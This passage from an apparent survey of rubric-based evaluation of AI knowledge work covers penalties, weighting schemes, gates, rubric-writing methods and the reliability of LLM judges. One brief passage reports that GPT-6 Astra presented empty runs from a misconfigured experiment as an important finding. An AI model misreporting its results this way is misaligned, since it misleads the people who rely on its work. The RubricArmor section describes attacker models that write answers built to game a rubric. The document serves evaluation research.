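Longer work gives a grader more to penalize. The contract rubric awards at most 16 points, but the possible deductions grow with every clause the memo discusses. If a careful system misstates 5% of clauses, it loses an average of 0.15 points for each extra clause. Summarizing 20 more clauses would lower its expected score by 3 points, about 19% of the maximum, even though 19 of the 20 statements would probably be right and useful. In JudgmentBench, an LLM judge's deductions grew as the quality of the legal work rose.

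Making a single deduction for all misstated clauses removes this pressure, but then errors after the first don't lower the score. The rubric could instead base the deduction on the share of statements that are wrong. That treats long and short memos alike, but a system could reduce its share of wrong statements by adding obvious true ones. Capping the total deduction is a compromise, though the rubric's author has to guess where to set the cap.

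Penalties also cover only the faults their author foresaw. Suppose a memo earns all 16 points but treats the share sale as a purchase of assets. It advises the lawyer to ask for consent under the four contracts that forbid a transfer, although those clauses don't apply to a share sale. The memo quotes every clause accurately, so the penalty for misstated clauses doesn't apply and the memo scores 100%. If the lawyer follows the advice, she will contact four companies for no reason and may spread news of the sale.

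A broader penalty, such as "contains misleading advice", would cover this fault, but graders would be more likely to disagree about when it applies. Gumus's penalty for irrelevant sources shows how such disagreement can change rankings. Three LLM judges graded the same 169 answers and applied the penalty to 1%, 5% and 43% of them, apparently because they differed over whether a relevant but indirect source counts as irrelevant. On the main version of the benchmark, three pairs of agents differed enough to rank under the judge that applied the penalty most often, but none did under the original judge. Without the penalty, no pair differed enough to rank under either judge.

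A disputed penalty affects scores more than most disputed criteria because it usually carries more points. On a rubric with 12 positive points, a disagreement about the irrelevant-source penalty changes a score by 33 percentage points, while a disagreement about whether the answer describes harms changes it by 8.

Judges can also apply a penalty when the fault isn't there. Gumus sent each criterion to the judge with an empty answer, and the judge counted the empty answer as a refusal on 14 of 30 questions. After Gumus reworded the penalty to require an explicit refusal, the check passed. In the main experiments, the judge still penalized nine runs that had reached their message limit, because it treated each run's unfinished last line as an attempt to avoid the question.

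One fault lowers a score twice when a penalty overlaps a positive criterion. In Gumus's rubric, an answer earns 2 points if it states the certainty of the evidence within one level of the review's rating, on a scale from very low to high. It loses 3 points if it states a certainty more than one level too high. Any answer that loses the 3 points also misses the 2, so its score is 5 points lower. An otherwise perfect answer would score 58% instead of 100%, or 50% if the judge also withheld the point for suitably cautious wording.

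Deducting points twice for the same error may be deliberate, since overstating certainty can do more harm than understating it. But a rubric author who reads the weights one at a time would think the error lowers the score by only 3 points. Redundant positive criteria cause the same problem, and checking which criteria tend to fail together would reveal both kinds of overlap.

A large penalty can act as a gate without being labelled as one. Gumus counts a score below 60% as a failure. An answer that earns all 12 points but cites one source the agent never retrieved scores (12 − 6)/12, or 50%, and fails. Of 639 answers by agents that had read the relevant review, 15 failed, and all 15 would have passed without the two citation penalties. Whether they deserved to fail depends on the citations. Software applies the unretrieved-source penalty by comparing the answer with the record of the agent's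 searches, so it can't distinguish an invented paper from a real one that the model cited from memory.

### Rubrics made only of penalties

The standard formula doesn't work if every criterion is a penalty, because the denominator is zero. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate formula in that case:

score = 1 − penalty points charged / penalty points possible

Suppose the contract memo loses 6 points for advising the lawyer to close the sale without the bank's consent, 3 for misstating a clause and 1 for running over two pages. A memo whose only fault is a misstated clause scores 1 − 3/10, or 70%, while a blank page scores 100% because it has none of these faults.

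The score also depends on the penalties for faults that no system commits. If the author adds a 10-point penalty for inventing a contract, and no system does so, the same memo's score rises to 1 − 3/20, or 85%. A rubric that lists many severe but unlikely faults will therefore make every system look good.

A rubric made up of penalties favors cautious or empty responses when used alone, but it is still useful when another check confirms that the work is there. For example, code could check that the memo names the three contracts, and the penalties could then lower the score of a memo that passes.

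A rubric can also become penalty-only by accident. Autorubric lets a judge abstain when it can't assess a criterion, and one setting drops unassessed criteria from the calculation. If a judge abstains on all the positive criteria, only the penalties remain, and the score starts at 100%.

### Where the weights come from

People set most weights by judging how important each item is. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests answers about pancreatic cancer, lets rubric writers award up to 10 points for an item according to its clinical and informational importance, and deduct up to 10 for misleading content. In LIFESEARCH, annotators chose weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The GAIK project's *Report Writing Evaluation* deducts 2 points for a serious fault, 1 for a medium one and 0.5 for a minor one, and advises users to adjust these defaults to the type of report.

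None of these scales includes guidance for telling a 6 from a 7. Experts can usually say that the bank matters more than the page limit, but they have no obvious way to decide whether it matters four or eight times as much.

Yang, Pan and colleagues tried to derive weights from those easier judgments in *Not All Criteria Matter* (October 2026). They begin with the danger of weighting every criterion equally. In one example, an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

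In their method, a language model sees the task and two criteria at a time and decides which criterion is more important. It sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if both verdicts agree. The method records the result as a fixed ratio α, so that if criterion i beats criterion j, then i should have α times the weight of j. Ties and contradictory verdicts count as a ratio of 1. All the ratios go into a matrix A, and the weights w are the solution of

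Aw = λw

where λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. This solution, the matrix's principal eigenvector, is a compromise between all the comparisons.

Suppose the contract rubric has three criteria, and the model decides that the bank advice is more important than the lease advice, and that both are more important than the page limit. Let α be 2:

| | Bank | Lease | Page limit | Resulting weight |
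|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 49% |
| Lease | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 31% |
| Page limit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 20% |

The three ratios don't fit together perfectly. If the bank counts twice as much as the lease, and the lease twice as much as the page limit, the bank should count four times as much as the page limit, but the method allows only a ratio of 2. The consistency index measures the misfit:

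CI = (λ − K) / (K − 1)

K is the number of criteria, and the index is zero when every ratio is consistent with the others. Here λ is 3.05 and the index is about 0.03. If the model's comparisons had been inconsistent, with the page limit ranked above the bank, λ would be 3.5 and the index 0.25, and all three criteria would get equal weight. When the index is too high for the number of criteria, the method prompts the model to redo all its comparisons and keeps the new set only if it is more consistent.

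Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six sets of answer pairs, with the better answer in each pair labeled. A rubric scored a pair correctly if it gave the better answer the higher score. All the methods used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed.

| Test set | Equal weights | Weights a model assigned directly | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
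| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| RM-Chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Chat-Hard | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Precise-IF | 72.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Weights from the comparisons improved accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights. Asking the model for all the weights at once changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. Part of the gain from the comparisons probably comes from accounting for overlap between criteria, because a simpler method that reduces the weight of correlated criteria gained 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the comparisons.

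The improvement is consistent but modest. Even with the best weights, the rubric scored the worse answer at least as high as the better one in a fifth to two-fifths of the pairs on most of the test sets. Better weights can't make up for a missing criterion or correct a wrong verdict. Yang and colleagues also chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each test set, which may make the method look slightly better than it is, although accuracy was stable across all the α values they tried from 2 up.

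Two limits matter more for knowledge work. Yang and colleagues removed the rubrics' original weights, so the study doesn't show whether a model's comparisons produce better weights than an expert would assign. They also warn that the model may lack the knowledge to compare criteria in specialized fields such as healthcare, and suggest adding comparisons by experts. A lawyer could supply these fairly quickly for a contract rubric with 12 criteria, which has only 66 pairs to compare.

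The method also produces only positive weights, so it can't set a penalty. An author could have experts compare a fault with a benefit, for example by asking whether they prefer a memo that omits the lease or one that misstates a clause. Their answers would directly test the choice that determined whether the short or the thorough memo scored higher.

### PaperBench: passing weights up a tree

Long rubrics need another way to control the weights, because a topic with many small criteria can outweigh the rest. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, does this by arranging its requirements in a tree. An agent receives a machine-learning paper and must write code from scratch that reproduces its results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) divides the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 small requirements, and a judge passes or fails each one.

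The requirements are the leaves of the tree. The top item might be that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. The next level lists those contributions, and lower levels divide each one into smaller parts. Each item is weighted against the others under the same parent item, based on importance, not difficulty. A parent item's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, calculated level by level up to the top.

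The contract memo could use a small tree. Suppose identifying the contracts and giving advice each count for half:

| Branch | Leaf | Share of the branch | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (50%) | Warehouse lease | 1/3 | 16.7% |
| | Bank loan | 1/3 | 16.7% |
| | Software licence | 1/3 | 16.7% |
| Advice (50%) | Bank loan | 1/2 | 25% |
| | Warehouse lease | 1/4 | 12.5% |
| | Software licence | 1/4 | 12.5% |

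A memo that names all three contracts but gives good advice only about the bank scores 50% + 25%, or 75%. If the author later splits the bank advice into five smaller criteria, those five share the same 25%. In a flat rubric with one point per criterion, the same split would raise the bank advice from one-sixth of the score to half. The tree keeps the weights the same however finely the author splits a criterion, though the weights themselves may still be wrong.

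Each leaf in a PaperBench rubric checks whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Starace and colleagues point out that matching results would be enough in principle, since that is what replication means. They added the other two checks so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

The best agent in the original main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. A year later, *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reported 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 33.7% for its own system, AiScientist, running the open-weight model GLM-5. The newer runs had up to 24 hours per paper instead of 12 and were graded by a different judge, so not all of the increase is due to better agents. On a subset of three papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates reached 41.4% after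 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts at each paper.

Scores are much higher on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades only whether the code looks correct. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% for a system using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on the two versions (r = 0.48). Some of the partial credit on the full benchmark therefore comes from code that may never produce the paper's results.

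### Partial credit and usable work

Partial credit helps developers see progress before a system can finish a job, but customers usually want to know whether the work is fit to use. Epoch AI's Automation Reports, from October 2026, show how much partial scores can differ from judgments of whether the work is usable. The tasks are jobs Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the rubrics contain the standards Epoch applies to its employees.

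*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those empty runs as an important finding about the models' abilities. A report like that can meet the criteria for running the experiment, analysing the data and describing the results even though its main conclusion is wrong.

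The selection of tasks partly explains why every output failed. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a collection drops each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain. The 65% figure is more surprising because it shows that work can meet most of its criteria and still be unusable.

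An average also doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. Suppose one system completes 65 of 100 tasks perfectly and produces nothing for the other 35, while another meets 65% of the criteria on every task. Both average 65%, but an employer could use 65 of the first system's outputs and perhaps none of the second's.

UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark of 93 replication tasks in fields from antenna design to robotics, reports two numbers for each agent. The partial score is the agent's average rubric score, and the full rate is the share of tasks on which it scores above 90%. In October 2026, the partial scores of ten agents ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%, but the best agent scored above 90% on only 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, none of the ten agents scored above 90%.

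With a threshold, a response can still pass despite a small fault if it does well elsewhere. If the contract memo needs 90% of its 16 points, it can miss any one-point criterion and pass. That is harmless if the point is for a clear heading, but not if it is for warning the lawyer to wait for the bank.

A gate prevents good performance elsewhere from hiding the faults it covers. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that talk to patients, scores each conversation from 1 to 5 on several rubrics and requires at least a 3 to pass. Each rubric lists critical errors that force a score of 1. The GAIK project likewise suggests that serious faults in legal or compliance reports may deserve automatic rejection.

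Grading errors do more damage with gates than with ordinary penalties. If a judge wrongly decides that a perfect contract memo misstates a clause, an ordinary penalty lowers its score from 100% to 81.25%, while a gate lowers it to zero. Each added gate makes it more likely that a good memo will be rejected, because a mistake on any one gate is enough. If Gumus had made the irrelevant-source penalty a gate, one judge would have failed 43% of the answers and another would have failed 1%.

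A gate should therefore check for a fault that is both fatal and easy to recognize. "Misstates any clause" is too broad for the contract memo, because it rejects the thorough memo for a wrong renewal date. The gate could instead fail any memo that advises the lawyer to complete the sale before the bank has consented or the company has repaid the loan, however many other points the memo earned. If the rubric took off 1 point for each minor misstatement, the thorough memo would score 13/16, or 81.25%.

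## How rubrics are written, and what each method misses

Weights and gates apply only to criteria that someone has thought to write down, and each method of writing or testing those criteria misses different kinds of work. An expert can write them from the task alone, or from a worked solution and a list of likely mistakes. They can also come from comparing better and worse outputs, or from a language model's draft that an expert corrects. A benchmark maker can also test a finished rubric against deliberately bad answers or against the verdicts of several judges.

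### Writing from the task alone

In the oldest method, an expert reads the instruction and lists what a good response must do before any system attempts the task. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a strict version of this method. Its nine annotators included practitioners and PhD candidates, and its tasks covered chat, instruction following, science, coding and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. Most tasks had four to six criteria.

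The annotators wrote the rubric without seeing the responses it would grade, so they couldn't tailor criteria to a response they liked. They also had to include requirements that the instruction only implies. A walking tour for elderly visitors, for example, needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

The reviewer kept only criteria that had consensus, which makes a rubric more reliable but less complete. If two lawyers each have an independent 70% chance of thinking of a requirement, there is a 91% chance that at least one will think of it but only a 49% chance that both will. If only one lawyer noticed that the bank loan in the contract memo task allows early repayment, a consensus rule would drop that fact. Graders need it to accept memo B, which proposes repaying the bank instead of asking for its consent.

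The main drawback is the expert time required, since each task here needed two authors and a reviewer. Zhang and colleagues don't report the hours, but they say relying on experts limited the size of their benchmark. HealthBench's physicians wrote an average of 185 criteria each.

Experts may also misjudge which criteria matter. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with ratings from simulated experts of how essential each criterion was. The correlation averaged 0.195 and was negative in 10 of the rubrics, where criteria the simulated experts rated less essential tended to carry more points. The human experts may have been right in some of these cases.

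With this method, rubric writers can't anticipate work outside their own experience. A lawyer who has always asked banks for consent will probably make that a requirement in the rubric. This may be why rigid criteria were more common in human-written rubrics than in synthetic ones.

### Working backwards from likely mistakes

For *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), practitioners explained the solution and the likely mistakes before anyone wrote a criterion. The benchmark, released in April 2026, has 223 tasks, most of them from real incidents, that test whether a system recognizes what kind of problem it faces.

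One task asks for the goals of a performance improvement plan, a formal document that tells an employee what they must achieve to keep their job. The employee is a senior engineer whose behavior has driven away three colleagues. He is the only person who understands several critical systems, and he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination. The expert's key insight is that the plan may become evidence in another lawsuit.

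Maloo builds each rubric in three stages:

1. Practitioners talk through the task, and annotators record the solution, the key insight and the errors a less experienced person would make. The notes for an average task include 12.2 signals to spot in the material, 8.3 predicted errors and 5.7 draft criteria.
2. At least three language models each write 15 criteria from these notes.
3. Maloo picks the best of the 45 or more drafts, resolves conflicts and checks the result against the notes.

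The finished rubric has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". The mandatory criteria form a gate, so missing one means a score of zero. A response that meets them all scores

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria it meets. With three of the five good-to-have criteria and two of the five ideal ones, it scores 0.40 + 0.21 + 0.10, or 71%.

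To find the mandatory criteria for the engineer's plan, Maloo asked how he could contest each conventional goal in court:

| Conventional goal | The engineer's likely argument | Mandatory criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Take part in code reviews | Colleagues refused to cooperate | Every goal depends on his actions alone |
| Behave professionally | The manager applied a biased standard | Every goal has an objective yes-or-no result |
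| Get good feedback from peers | Colleagues conspired against him | No goal relies on peer reviews |

The other two require the plan to make documenting his systems a main goal, and require the response to acknowledge the risk of a lawsuit.

Maloo then checks whether a response could make the predicted errors and still meet every mandatory criterion. If it could, the rubric is too easy and needs tightening. The tight version of the bank criterion would fail this test because it passes memo C, which makes the predictable mistake of treating the bank's silence as consent.

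The too-easy test finds only false passes. To look for false fails, Maloo imagines a competent response and adjusts the rubric if that response would miss a mandatory criterion. This helps only with approaches to the task that Maloo can imagine.

The engineer's plan shows how a good response could fail. The instruction asks only for the goals. A response could give five excellent ones and leave out the lawsuit because the engineer will read them, but it would score zero for not acknowledging the risk.

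Another task puts the system in charge of a company with six months of money left. It must choose between layoffs and a 40% pay cut for everyone, which would save the same amount. A mandatory criterion requires it to choose layoffs, because a pay cut would drive away the employees who can most easily find other jobs. A response that chose the pay cut but gave those employees shares to make them stay would address the same risk and still score zero.

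Claude Opus 4.6 passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks, the highest rate among the 16 models Maloo tested. The engineer's plan was one of 107 tasks on which every model failed the gate. Responses that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria, and Maloo concludes that the models did competent work on the wrong problem. That fits the engineer's plan, where models set goals that depended on his colleagues. But overly narrow mandatory criteria would produce the same pattern, and Maloo has no human results for comparison. If experienced managers who hadn't seen the rubrics also scored zero on many tasks, the criteria would be at fault.

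Maloo doesn't report what the rubrics cost. Each task required a structured consultation and then a selection of criteria, so the method probably costs more than writing a list directly. But someone who disagrees with a rubric can use the notes to write another.

### Comparing better and worse outputs

A person or a model can also derive criteria from the differences between a better and a worse response to the same task. If the better contract memo advises getting the bank's consent before the sale and the worse one advises contacting the bank afterwards, the comparison produces a criterion about timing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls rubrics of this kind "behavior-grounded" because they depend on what models have already done.

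OpenRubrics applies the idea on a large scale. It is a collection of questions paired with rubrics, which developers use to train models that write rubrics. Online rubric elicitation compares a model's current responses with reference responses during training and adds criteria for the differences, so the rubric changes as the model does.

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several rubric-writing methods on pairs of responses where the better response was already known. A rubric earned one point for scoring the better response higher and half a point for a tie. Over nine test sets, rubrics from a model trained with the OpenRubrics method averaged 68.0%, while rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote directly from the task averaged 70.1%. The two were level on difficult chat questions, but the trained model was 15 points behind on safety.

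Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that doesn't carry over to new fields. The trained model also had only 8 billion parameters, which may explain part of the difference. Another method, Chasing the Tail, compares several strong and varied responses and reached 74.0%.

This method takes little human work if ranked pairs already exist, because a model can compare the responses. Otherwise, someone first has to judge which response is better without a rubric.

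Writing criteria from the differences between two responses misses anything the responses have in common. If both memos overlook a consent clause in an amendment, the comparison won't produce a criterion about it. If both propose asking the bank for consent, it won't produce one about repaying the loan instead. A comparison can also lead to criteria based on differences that don't matter, such as the better memo's use of a table.

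### Letting a model write the first draft

A language model can cheaply draft a rubric from the instruction alone. RubricBench, released in March 2026, measures how well such rubrics work. It contains 1,147 comparisons, each with a task, two responses and a record of which response people preferred. Zhang and colleagues had LLM judges choose between the responses with no rubric, a rubric the judge wrote, and a rubric written by human annotators.

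| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven judges tested did better with human-written rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 points. Human graders showed a similar gap on a sample of 100 comparisons. They were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, so the judges' grading ability doesn't explain the difference.

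Generating more rubrics didn't help either. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% no matter how many of its own rubrics it sampled, but reached 75% with just two human criteria per task.

The models' rubrics often failed responses that were right to refuse or ask a question. In one case, a user asks how much 120,000 in savings will be worth after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the calculation, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher. A rubric like that would also fail a contract memo that asks for a schedule missing from the lease. On safety tasks, where the right response is often to refuse, Gemini 3 Flash scored 25% with its own rubrics and 91% with human ones.

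RubricBench is good evidence that models prompted with only the instruction miss important criteria, but its design probably makes the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics look larger than it would be on ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult comparisons, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, which is why some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. The human rubrics were also written by two people, checked by a reviewer and tested on other responses, so the gap partly reflects a more careful process.

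The gap may also depend on the model. JudgeBench contains pairs of responses, one of them objectively correct. When Yang and colleagues had models write rubrics for it directly from the task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rubrics ranked 62.1% of the pairs correctly and GLM-5.1's ranked 85.4%. A model that can solve the problem can put the answer in the rubric, but this helps much less when the task is to give advice.

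RubricBench also can't show how often human rubrics reject good work. It compares two responses per task and counts a rubric as correct if it favors the better one, even if both fail most of the rubric's criteria. A benchmark with a pass mark needs rubrics that pass good responses, including unusual ones, and comparing two responses per task can't establish whether they do.

Writing a rubric from several points of view can fill some of the gaps. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write criteria as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each role wrote three to seven criteria with weights from 1 to 3, and software combined the lists and removed exact duplicates. With GPT-OSS-120B as both writer and judge, the judge was right on 74.8% of JudgeBench pairs using the combined rubric, compared with 67.8% using a rubric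 from a single general-purpose writer.

The variety of roles mattered more than the number of criteria. With a much smaller model, running the general-purpose writer five times gave 45.1% on JudgeBench, while using the five roles gave 55.1%.

The method takes only five model calls per task, but the same five roles write every rubric. The subject expert adapts to the question, but a task that needs both a tax adviser and a property lawyer still gets only one expert. Redundant criteria also remain if their wording differs.

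No expert corrected the roles' drafts in these experiments. KWBench comes closer to dividing the work between models and people, since its models draft from practitioners' notes and a person chooses among the results. None of these studies compares a corrected draft with a rubric that an expert wrote alone, so the time saved and the quality lost are unknown. An expert reading a draft may notice a wrong criterion more easily than a missing one. Experts who write down the key points before opening the draft, as KWBench's practitioners do, can check the draft against them.

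### Attacking the rubric with bad answers

KWBench's author predicts how responses will go wrong, while RubricArmor has a model write those responses. It starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the task, then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but seriously fail the task, and names the flaw.
2. A judge applies the rubric. If the answer gets full marks, a second judge, who can't see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
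3. If it is, another model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the flaw.
4. The first judge checks that the bad answer now loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change. In one example, the original rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repaired rubric catches the mistake.

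Yang and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed. The middle column shows average accuracy over the nine test sets, and the last shows accuracy on the difficult chat questions alone.

| Version | Average | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the task, no repair | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Attacker describes flaws but writes no answer | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| Model writes an answer without deliberate flaws | 72.8% | 70.8% |
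| Full method | 77.1% | 78.7% |

Asking a model to criticize its own rubric did little to improve it, and made rubrics worse on difficult chat. Yang and colleagues suggest that fixing unconfirmed flaws can make a rubric penalize valid responses. The full method improved the rubrics without making them much longer. On JudgeBench, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

This method needs no expert, but each rubric takes several rounds of model calls. One model also fills every role except that of the judge that applies the rubric. If that model hasn't learned that a bank's silence isn't consent, it may neither write memo C as an attack nor detect the flaw.

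The larger weakness is that the attacks look only for false passes. The models are told not to exclude valid alternatives, but no step tests the rubric on a good answer that takes an unusual approach. Repeated repairs could therefore make a rubric increasingly strict on work like memo B. A second attacker could try to write good answers that the rubric fails, but someone would have to confirm that they were good, probably a lawyer in the case of legal advice.

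### Keeping the criteria that judges agree on

Another approach is to generate too many criteria and keep the ones that perform well. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use two statistical filters. The first estimates how consistently judges can apply a criterion:

q = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) / (2 + outputs judged)

The added 1 and 2 keep a criterion from getting a perfect estimate on little evidence. At the strictest setting, a criterion needs a q of at least 0.80.

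The two graders' verdicts on the bank criterion show what this filter favors. The filter needs at least three judges, so this example assumes a third grader who agrees with the first two whenever they agree with each other. Under the loose version, the first two agreed on two of the four memos, which gives a q of 3/6.

| Version | q | Result | Correct verdicts by the first two graders |
|---|---|---|---|
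| Loose | 3/6 = 0.50 | Removed | 6 of 8 |
| Middle | 4/6 = 0.67 | Removed | 7 of 8 |
| Tight | 5/6 = 0.83 | Kept | 4 of 8 |

The filter keeps the version with the most wrong verdicts, because it measures only agreement.

Chen and colleagues report that the filter raised agreement with human verdicts on JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, from 0.604 to 0.743. Judges and people agree more on the criteria that remain, but this doesn't show that those criteria cover the work as well as the full set did. A criterion's q was also only weakly correlated with its agreement with people (r = 0.127).

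The second filter looks for criteria that separate the systems under test. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. If a system has probability P of meeting a criterion, the criterion's information about that system's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a measures how sharply the criterion distinguishes stronger systems from weaker ones. With a = 1, the information is 0.25 when P is 50% but only 0.05 when P is 95%. The method then picks criteria one at a time, favoring those that add information about ability levels the earlier picks cover poorly.

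Grading only selected criteria can make a benchmark much cheaper to run. On one set of financial tasks, 49 selected criteria ranked the systems about as well as 131 random ones. But selecting them first requires each judge to grade every system on every criterion in the pool. With 624 criteria, 15 systems and three judges, that takes 28,080 verdicts.

However, the filter removes any criterion that every sampled system fails, because that criterion doesn't help rank them. If no current system notices the amendment with the fourth consent clause, the filter removes that criterion, and a later system that finds the clause gets no credit. The filter also removes any criterion that every sampled system meets, even if it would catch a serious fault in a future system. Filtering also can't add a criterion that was missing from the original pool, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

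### Does seeing outputs first solve the problem?

Rubric authors can find their blind spots by reading some outputs before they finish the rubric. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) recommends that instructors grade a sample of exam answers and add rules for what they find, because a rubric written in advance may omit common strategies that are partly correct.

Fu and colleagues tested this fairly directly by having a single general-purpose writer produce rubrics with and without a sample response to the task. The sample improved accuracy for all five models on all three benchmarks, by 2.8 to 13.4 points. Some accuracies were lower than guessing between two responses would give, probably because ties counted as errors. Part of the gain may therefore come from more detailed criteria that produce fewer ties. Even so, such a consistent improvement suggests that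 an example helps a writer think of criteria.

An example answer can also mislead the rubric writer. In the RubricArmor experiment, revising rubrics after reading an answer without deliberate flaws raised average accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered accuracy on difficult chat by 3.8 points.

The rubric's author also sees only the routes that the sampled systems take. If a share p of a system's good outputs take a certain route, the probability that a sample of n good outputs doesn't include it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A route that appears in 5% of good memos will be absent from a sample of 20 good memos 36% of the time, and from a sample of 60 about 5% of the time. A larger sample doesn't help if the sampled systems never take the route.

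Writing a rubric with a sample response in view can tie it to what models could do at the time, as one of Fu and colleagues' rubrics shows. The user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company listed on NASDAQ, a US stock exchange. The multi-role rubric, which was written this way, gives its highest weight to acknowledging that covering every company is impractical. That suits a chatbot answering in one message, but a team of agents that analysed every company would do what the user asked and still lose those points.

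Adding some human work to the sample, or keeping the criteria that experts wrote before seeing any outputs, makes a rubric less likely to fail good work that differs from the sample. A benchmark maker can also measure the problem by leaving one system's outputs out of the sample. The author writes the rubric using outputs from the other systems, and experts who haven't seen the rubric pick out good work from every system, including the one left out. If the rubric fails 5% of the good work from the systems its author read and 20% from the one left out, it probably favors work that resembles the sample.

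## Who applies the rubric: the reliability of LLM judges

Applying a rubric with 30 criteria to 100 tasks and ten systems requires 30,000 verdicts. Few benchmark makers can pay experts for that many, so most use an LLM judge. The judge usually receives the task, the work product and one or more criteria, and returns a verdict on each, often with a short explanation.

### One criterion per call, or the whole list

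When a judge sees one criterion per call, its verdict on one part of a memo can't affect its verdict on another. People who rate several qualities at once often let one rating influence the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite evidence of related effects in LLM judges. The drawback of separate calls is that a rubric with 16 criteria needs 16 of them per memo, although the cost rises much less than the number of calls.

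A judge that gets the whole list reads the memo once and returns all 16 verdicts together. It can see where two criteria overlap, but an early mistake may carry over into later verdicts.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried both procedures with three LLM judges on 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion from seven benchmarks with human verdicts. The choice of procedure changed individual results but none of their main conclusions about the judges' accuracy or shared mistakes.

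### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation between runs comes from temperature. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably occur because the provider's computers batch requests and round numbers slightly differently each time.

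The format of the judge's answer can affect grades more than random variation between runs does. When Yorke had the judge return only a label, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in an unchanged rerun, and the overall score fell by about 4 points.

Switching judges also reveals disagreements that rerunning one judge can't. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined 15 pairs of models whose order seemed predictable. Twelve of the expected orders held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held across every judge.

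Clear criteria can remove most of the variation between runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Three different judges also agreed substantially with one another, which *SWE Atlas* attributes to atomic criteria that a judge can apply without further context.

But a judge can repeat the same wrong score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that judges scored essays consistently but that each erred in its own direction, which averaging several runs of the same judge can't correct.

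### Spoiling answers on purpose

One way to test a judge and its rubric together is to damage an answer and see whether the score falls. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026) did this by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting parts at random or adding irrelevant text. The answers came from HealthBench and from WildBench, which grades chatbots' replies to real users' requests against checklists.

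Reversing sentences lowered scores, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in score as the share of reversed sentences goes from none to all, reversing a tenth of an answer's sentences lowers the score by about 4 points out of 100 on HealthBench and 5.5 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. It often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

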